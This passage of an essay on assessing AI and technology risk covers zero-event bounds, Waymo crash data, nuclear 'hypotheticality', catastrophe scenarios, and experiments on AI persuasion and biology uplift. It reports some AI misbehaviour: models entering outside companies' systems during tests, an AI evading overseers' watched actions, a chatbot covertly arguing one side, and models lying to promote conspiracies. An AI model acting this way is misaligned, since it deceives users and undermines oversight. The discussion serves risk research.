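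In one of the paper's examples, Meta told investors in January 2026 that its AI projects "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. At the end of that month, Meta said in its next filing that the projects "have introduced" such risks, but did not mention the hacked accounts. An investor could not tell from the change of tense that anyone had been harmed. The tense can matter legally, because the SEC has charged companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred.

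### What a record of no harm can show

Sometimes the record contains no events at all. This does not show that the risk is zero, but it does limit how large the risk is likely to be. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of causing harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. A high value of *p* would make a clean record very surprising, so the usual method is to find the value at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

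(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the pharmacy's engineer had asked the assistant 300 questions and found no dangerous answers, the bound would be 3/300, or 1%. With 50,000 questions a month, a rate of 1% would still mean 500 dangerous answers a month. The true rate could be well below 1%, but any rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no dangerous answers in 300 questions. The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases to which people later apply it.

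### Deaths and injuries in driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used a US benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

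The shorter distance has since become achievable because driverless cars now carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If no one had died in a crash involving those cars, the upper bound would be 3 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which almost matches the 2016 benchmark.

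The zero is only an illustration, because people have died in such crashes. On January 19, 2025 (the date given in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*), a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a dog and a passenger in one of the other cars. According to Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area, federal records show this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In the next known case, that September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a car park, according to the company's report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist died. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* adds that the crash also involved a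 second car, whose driver fled, and that the Waymo was empty. A third death, in Dallas, falls outside the period. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported in August that a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

At least two fatal crashes therefore occurred in the 271.3 million miles. With two events, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the benchmark. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have averaged about three deaths over the same distance, and by chance would have had two or fewer about 43% of the time. So the deaths do not show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than the average driver. Waymo also says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not publish them as a separate category.

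Crashes that other drivers caused can be left out of Waymo's count only if they are also left out of the human benchmark, which includes deaths from such crashes. Leaving them out of Waymo's count alone would bring it back to zero, because another vehicle ran into the Waymo in both cases. This is a common pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which discusses 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

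Injuries are common enough to allow a clear comparison. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The approximate counts below are derived from the company's published reductions, except that the expected number of deaths uses RAND's national benchmark.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers |
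|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Death | At least 2 | About 3 |

The last two rows show why the expected number matters more than the number observed. Luck can't explain only three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, but it could easily explain two deaths where they would have had three.

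The comparison needs some care because the injury figures come from Waymo itself, though it has to report crashes to the federal regulator and publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. Waymo weights the figures for human drivers towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises them to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

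Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports their finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in four cities. IIHS could calculate this only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and that Waymo's competitors keep their mileage private. The public therefore can't calculate a rate from the crashes those companies report, and it has the same problem with chatbots.

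### What records leave out

Car crashes are among the best-recorded harms, yet about a third of those that cause injuries are never reported to the police. Records of harm from AI surely miss a much larger share. A student or employee who uses a chatbot against the rules has good reason to hide it, and Li and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to publish the problems they find during design and testing. The databases also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries, because the press covers them most.

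Slow and diffuse harms are missing for a different reason. If people gradually lose a skill because software does the work for them, there is no single event for an editor to enter. It may also be impossible to separate the harm from the effects of other causes, as with Hansson's chemical that slightly raised the rate of an already common cancer. Rao and colleagues also found that academic researchers put much of their emphasis on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of recorded incidents. A database of events would contain few such harms even if they were widespread, so this low share doesn't show that academics worry too much about them.

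For rare disasters, the record is too short. Suppose that some kind of AI disaster could happen at most once a year, and that ten years have passed without one. By the exact version of the calculation above, this rules out only annual probabilities above about 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. A few years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk that almost anyone would find intolerable.

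AI systems change quickly. Years of reports about deepfakes and biased software gave little idea of how likely AI models were to enter outside companies' computer systems during tests, as several did in 2026. Even Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, and each new version starts with no miles of its own. Waymo therefore has to use other evidence, including simulations, to decide whether to release a new version. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

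## Scenarios and arguments about possible harm

Engineers usually make a machine safer by building it, seeing how it fails and correcting the design. Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led nuclear energy programmes in West Germany, argued that this method was unacceptable for the worst reactor accidents because no country was large enough for the experiment. Engineers therefore had to reason about accidents that must never happen. He called this condition "hypotheticality" in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973, published in *Minerva* in 1974).

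### Safety without trial and error

Reactor engineers could still test a pressure vessel, a control rod or a pump separately and infer how the whole plant would behave, but the inference relied on their assumptions about how the parts would interact. Testing larger units made them less dependent on those assumptions. However, a test of an entire plant shows little more than that this plant worked on that day, in the condition it was in.

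Engineers could also add backup systems. Häfele thought enough of them could push the probability of failure below any figure a regulator chose, but never to zero. An engineer can understand the physics of a control rod and still not know the exact state of every part when an accident begins, just as Newton's laws can't predict where an apple will land without measurements of its position and speed. Häfele called the remaining risk the "residual risk". He expected arguments about it to stay inconclusive, because nobody could run the experiment that would settle them.

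Häfele's main example was a dispute about radiation from the normal operation of nuclear plants. Two American critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, started from evidence on doses of about 50 rem or more. In Häfele's simplified version of their calculation, each rem causes about 120 extra cancers per million people. American rules allowed 0.17 rem a year, which for 200 million people gives 120 × 200 × 0.17, or about 4,000 extra cancers a year. Under a stricter limit of 0.005 rem a year, the figure falls to 120. But 0.005 rem is about one ten-thousandth of the lowest doses in the evidence, and no experiment could show whether cancers still rose in proportion to dose at that level.

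Häfele proposed comparing such figures with the ordinary conditions of life, a method he called "embedding". Natural radiation averages about 0.12 rem a year, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains adds about 0.05. The new limit was low compared with the radiation people already lived with, but this does not establish whether the 120 cancers would occur or whether anyone should have to accept them. Häfele also favoured formal licensing hearings, where deadlines and determined opponents had forced designers like him to think harder. Such hearings are useful, but they can cover only accidents that someone has thought of.

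American regulators needed a rule for choosing those accidents. Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical* describes guidelines from 1961 that required designers to show that the "maximum credible accident" would not endanger people nearby. An accident generally counted as credible if a single equipment failure or human error could cause it. Under one proposed extension, accidents that needed more than three or four independent failures might count as incredible. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, conceded that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident.

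Counting failures is also misleading when one failure helps to cause the next. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators, who had misleading instrument readings about it, then cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted. According to Goumri, the industry's promoters had by then stopped calling severe accidents impossible and begun to call them "hypothetical", which allowed them to play down the damage. The criticism is fair, because the word describes the state of the evidence without indicating how likely an accident is.

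### How to build a scenario

The United States government requires insurers to work through imaginary terrorist attacks. Its 2024 request for data described a kind of attack that has never happened anywhere, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. In the scenario, the bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and a light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

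In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same, regularly and on a larger scale, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They argue that AI is harder to assess than, say, a new medicine. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the medicine causes it, whereas nobody has a full list of what frontier AI could do. They sort possible disasters into three groups: those already observed, those only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the third group to the second. Doing so is meant to correct what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen.

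One of their examples is a poisoning on the New York subway. (They class it as a bioweapon attack, although the poison is a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.) It shows how a scenario is put together:

1. The writers choose a harm and the actors. Here the actors are a terrorist and an AI system that can design new molecules.
2. They put the events in order and state who brings about each one. The terrorist asks the system for a poison, gains access to a laboratory, makes the poison and leaves traces of it in subway cars.
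3. They add the details that determine the size of the loss, such as the time of day and the number of passengers, in this case 5,000.
4. They look for a step at which a different action would have prevented the harm.
5. They change that step and follow the story again. If somebody is monitoring the AI system for such requests, security agencies can check laboratories for the ingredients or warn passengers.

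The result is a causal path that other people can inspect step by step. A chemist might object that nobody could make the poison with the equipment in the story, and the writers would then have to fix the story or drop it. Inspecting the path can also reveal that a weak point, such as the moment when the system answers the terrorist's request, has no safeguard. That finding does not depend on how likely the attack is.

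A scenario does not show how likely the harm is. Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each is 70% likely once the one before it has happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Extra details reduce the probability further. Insurers need the street corner to work out which buildings the Atlanta bomb would damage, but the chance of an attack at exactly that corner and hour is practically nil. An attack of this general kind is more likely than any single scenario, because a terrorist could attack many other places. Anyone who wants a useful probability has to estimate it for a class of similar events, and must first decide how wide to make the class. The terrorism exercise largely avoids this difficulty, because insurers have to estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is.

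### Joining scenarios to numbers

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure in which an agency writes a scenario and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance. The underwriters estimate both the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens. The agency then combines these estimates with figures for past disasters, publishes the results with the scenario, and starts on the next one.

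Without the parts of the paper's model that deal with gradual change, the calculation is an expected value. If λ is the number of events expected in a year and ξ is the average loss from each, then

expected annual loss = (λ × ξ for observed disasters) + (λ × ξ for imagined disasters)

Suppose an insurer pays for two AI failures a year at $5 million each, or $10 million in total. Its underwriters also imagine a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $3 billion. This adds $30 million to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $40 million. An analyst who relies only on the record estimates $10 million. Another, who has thought about the disaster casually and counts only a fifth of its expected loss, estimates $16 million, which is $24 million too low. In general, if an analyst counts a share π of the disaster's expected loss, the error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where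 λ is the disaster's annual probability and ξ is the loss if it happens. In this example, the error is −0.8 × $30 million.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude that analysts who do not speculate will underestimate how often catastrophes happen. They measure the analysts' error against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true value, so the conclusion is less secure than their algebra suggests. If the real probability in the example is 0.1%, the true expected loss is $13 million. The analyst's estimate, based only on the record, is then $3 million too low, and the underwriters' estimate is $27 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses but assume that these average out to zero, which nobody can check before a catastrophe has occurred.

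The paper also considers what would happen if frightened writers sent their stories to equally frightened underwriters. A regulator might then ban or delay a technology because of a danger that hardly exists. The paper's main safeguard is to keep the two groups separate, since underwriters may find it easier to doubt a story they did not write. This seems sensible, but doubt doesn't make an estimate accurate. Underwriters can use past records to estimate the risk of house fires, but they have no such records for AI catastrophes.

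Some defenders of precaution would rather not have the single figure at all. Stirling (2016) criticises risk assessments that assign one overall probability to each possibility, as if analysts had already defined all the possibilities that matter. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to publish each scenario with its probability and loss partly answers this criticism, because a reader who thinks 1% is absurd can substitute another number and see what changes. But the proposal doesn't help with disasters that nobody has imagined, and readers could easily assume that a total for the scenarios written so far covers all the danger.

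A terrorist could learn from a detailed published scenario, and an AI system with harmful aims could use one to avoid the actions its overseers are watching for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although outsiders could not then check them. They also warn that writers tend to imagine events similar to ones they already know, and that disasters may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new way to attack a system. A regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule solely because someone has described a scenario in which the world ends.

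### Which possibilities deserve attention

People can write endless scenarios, so they need a way to decide which ones to take seriously. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), Hansson examines what he calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative version, someone argues that nobody should take an action because it could lead to a terrible result. This argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, a companion can reasonably tell him to stop because it might be loaded, even without any reason to think it is. But people can make mere possibility arguments against almost any action, and equally in favour of it.

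Hansson proposes two tests for arguments about possible harm. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might carry out military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that helps prevent wars. The second is to ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that almost any useful technology could do this, so it is no reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. An argument that fails either test loses its force, at least until someone makes it more specific.

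In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson gives four criteria for deciding when to worry about dangers that nobody has yet identified, and he suggests using them for mere possibilities as well:

- **Asymmetry.** A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it. By contrast, releasing a new species of earthworm involves much more uncertainty than not releasing it.
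- **Novelty.** Some physicists feared that a powerful new particle accelerator would create a form of matter that swallowed the Earth. Others dismissed the fear because particles from space with at least as much energy already hit the Earth all the time.
- **Limits in space and time.** A danger is less pressing if its effects can't spread far or last long.
- **Interference with complex systems in balance.** An ecosystem or the atmosphere may never recover from a major disturbance.

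In the subway scenario, an AI system that designs poisons might also design medicines. This opposite effect counts heavily against a proposal to ban the system, but much less against a proposal to refuse requests for poisons, since most medical researchers would hardly notice the refusals. The result of the first test therefore depends on the proposed action.

The scenario is weaker on alternative causes, because people can carry out such attacks without AI. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The argument therefore has to be narrower, and Carpenter and colleagues cite such a version by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that very few people both want to make such a weapon and know how, and that AI could teach those who want to but don't know how. Researchers can investigate this specific claim about what AI adds.

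How the case fares on Hansson's remaining criteria depends largely on the weapon. With either weapon, it is new that anyone can get expert advice by asking. But a nerve agent harms only people who come into contact with it, and it eventually breaks down. If the terrorist instead used AI to make a contagious virus, the harm could spread around the world, and the virus might establish itself permanently in people or animals. By Hansson's criteria the virus deserves more attention, although nobody has shown that it is more likely, and it could be much less likely if viruses are harder to make.

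These tests sort arguments without measuring anything, and they leave room for bias. Someone who dislikes a warning can nearly always think of an opposite effect and call it equally plausible. Hansson denies that comparing plausibility reintroduces probabilities, because two possibilities also cancel out when nobody can tell which is more plausible. But deciding that nobody can tell is a rough judgment of likelihood.

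### The objection that anything can be imagined

Hansson defends considering specific hypothetical disasters against the common objection that imagined disasters should count for nothing because anybody can imagine one. He grants that, for all anyone can prove, a small change to the Church of England's liturgy might trigger an ecological disaster in Africa. But he argues that possibilities of this kind exist on every side of every decision, so they cancel out and leave the more specific ones to consider. If all causes were this chaotic, all planning would be pointless, including planning based on records. Experience suggests they are not, since ecosystems withstand some disturbances and not others, and people have learned something about which ones.

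This answers the objection as critics usually put it, but a false alarm can still pass all of Hansson's tests. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, supposedly a newly discovered form of water, might grow by converting ordinary water until none was left, which would end life on Earth. Scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Yet the warning passed the tests because the substance was thought to be new, its predicted effects had no limit in space or time, and nobody feared that not making it would cause the same disaster.

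Hansson points out that if laboratories had obeyed the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater. A scenario that passes the tests therefore justifies an investigation, but not necessarily a ban. In this case, though, the investigation was itself the act that the letter warned against. A careful laboratory could at least have kept its samples small and sealed.

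### The record of early warnings

If imagined harms usually turned out to be real, governments would have good reason to act on more of them. The best-known collections of evidence on this are two volumes of case studies from the European Environment Agency, the second of which is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They describe hazards that caused serious harm after governments ignored early warnings and, in some cases, what the agency called "loud and late" ones. In a later chapter, the second volume concludes that societies have a limited capacity to prevent disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action.

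The cases support that conclusion, but they can't show how often warnings are right, because the agency chose hazards that had already proved real. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for such cases themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of publications. They confirmed a case only if a regulator had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

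Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, were still scientifically unresolved when Hansen and Tickner wrote. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, along with some cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly or where reducing one risk had increased another.

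Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of them is misplaced. They show convincingly in the first part of their review that critics of regulation had called many real risks false alarms. Some writers, for example, had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a government assessment found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. The same assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected, so a "real" risk in their review may still be smaller than people had feared.

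The claim that false alarms are rare is much weaker. If all the undecided cases proved false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33, more than a third of the list. The standard of proof also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Because they were studying regulation, they also left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine.

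More fundamentally, one collection consists of hazards that proved real and the other of alarms that critics had called false, so comparing their sizes reveals little about how often a new warning will be right. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. They would also have to account for successful precautions, which remove the evidence that they were needed.

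### The ozone layer and swine flu

In one of the agency's cases, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in 1974, on chemical grounds, that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other countries waited. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol.

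The scenario was right about the chemicals and the chlorine, but it did not include a hole over Antarctica, where icy clouds speed up the destruction of ozone. The European Environment Agency treats such surprises as inevitable, because some factors always lie outside the scope of a risk assessment. In this case the surprise made the danger worse. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) cite United Nations estimates that action on CFCs from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Those figures are also predictions, because nobody can count cases that did not occur.

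The swine flu alarm began with better evidence. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of the disease, and tests showed that it had spread to others on the base. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped the programme that December, after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic followed. Hansen and Tickner attribute some deaths to the response and say it used resources that the government could have spent on other health risks.

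Even a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic could have justified preparing for one, so the officials were not necessarily wrong to prepare just because none came. A better criticism is that they treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Some experts suggested stockpiling it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Stockpiling would have delayed vaccination if the virus had begun to spread quickly, but since no pandemic came, nobody would have needed the injection.

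## Experiments that test whether an imagined risk is real

Researchers can test some imagined harms on a small scale. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist could give the chain's AI assistant a copy of the drug database with some doses switched from milligrams to micrograms, then ask it 500 questions and count how many answers are a thousand times too high.

This would test only one step of the story. Before a customer comes to harm, the company that supplies the database has to change the units, the assistant has to misread them, and the customer has to follow the advice. The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

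P(units change) × P(wrong dose, if the units change) × P(customer follows the advice, if the dose is wrong)

The experiment estimates the second probability. If the assistant gets every dose wrong, the pharmacist learns that nothing protects customers from a change of units, but still doesn't know how often suppliers change units. A result near zero would be more decisive, because it would make the product of all three probabilities small whatever the other two are.

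Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, similarly describe much theoretical work on AI as a search for potential harms that researchers can then assess in real systems. They also distinguish a system's capabilities, roughly the best performance it can reach, from how it behaves once people are using it. Experiments on dangerous AI mostly measure capabilities. How often a harm happens in use also depends on what many people choose to do, which is much harder to reproduce in a study.

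### AI against champion debaters

People have long imagined that AI could talk voters out of their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI is better at this than skilled humans. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and recorded their planned analysis in advance so they could not pick a flattering one later.

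In the main experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they gave a second rating afterwards. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, so they could attribute any difference between the groups' second ratings to the conversations.

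The researchers chose 87 of the human persuaders through a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

| Persuader | Number of people | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
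|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | About 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

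The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from the number of factual claims it fits into a conversation (about 37, compared with 12 when slowed down). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. A scenario could hardly have revealed these findings. They give anyone looking for a safeguard two places to start, the number of claims and their accuracy.

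People can state an opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so the last experiment measured donations. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The researchers also offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on it.

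### Eight weeks of covert argument

To change an election, a persuader also has to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment that pays people to sit through a conversation ensures that they receive the message. If a campaign could get 2% of voters to complete a conversation like those in the experiment, an effect of 12.9 points on each of them would average about 0.26 points across the electorate, and about 0.04 after some months.

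Covert persuasion is such a worrying scenario because a chatbot that people use every day already has an audience. The company behind it, or somebody who had tampered with it, could make it argue for one side whenever politics came up, and its users would have no reason to be on their guard.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first group used the chatbot for eight weeks, and it quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

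Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 or so in the debaters' experiment, which measured average agreement on a scale.)

Before the experiment, a sensible person could easily have thought the covert chatbot more dangerous, since it had eight weeks and the advantage of secrecy, while the open one had a single conversation with someone who knew what it was doing. But secrecy also meant that the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and could not argue for long. That would fit with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the number of claims matters most, although the field experiment did not test this explanation.

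Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In one such experiment with 19,145 people, AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

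The conclusion is reasonable for open persuasion, but it doesn't settle which version would do more harm in total. Shifting every user by 1 point has the same total effect as shifting one user in 21 by 21 points. If fewer than about 5% of a chatbot's users would ever agree to an open argument about politics, the covert version would change opinion more overall. A company with hundreds of millions of users might find a 1-point shift well worth having. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may hold their views on other subjects more or less firmly.

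### From persuasive ability to influence

If AI can already out-argue champions, we should see some sign of it in politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of it in the real world and sees this as a reason to doubt that test results carry over. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly thinks meaningful influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study.

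The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that the harm is occurring, since campaigns would probably boast about a method that won them votes. But it is a weaker reason than it seems, because voters whose minds a chatbot had changed would not report this as a harm, and incident databases would miss it even if it were common. A shift of a percentage point or less would also be very hard to distinguish from everything else that moves opinion in an election year.

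*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions extremist groups that use AI to recruit at larger scale and influence operations that use it to write in many languages. The institute points out that these reported attempts do not show how well the influence works. The experiments do measure that, but only on people who have agreed to take part.

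A system's behavior also depends on its operator's instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could strengthen people's belief as well as weaken it. An instruction to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Forecasting from such a result therefore requires knowing which models people will use and with which instructions.

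### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The argument that AI could teach would-be attackers to make biological weapons depends on a beginner being able to use a model to get real laboratory work done, which researchers can test safely with harmless tasks. AI models already do very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score does not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

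In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

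AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule one out. The margin of error runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, and a statistical model that pooled all the results gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement, though the results were also consistent with no improvement. The trial is best read as evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time.

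The experts had expected more of the AI group to succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. Their median prediction was a success rate of 27% for the AI group. The virologists knew the work best but were furthest off, with a median of 40%, though there were only 17 of them. They had also greatly overestimated how many people would succeed without AI, so part of their mistake had nothing to do with AI.

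AI helps more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable experimental plan with AI as with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that the benefit may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

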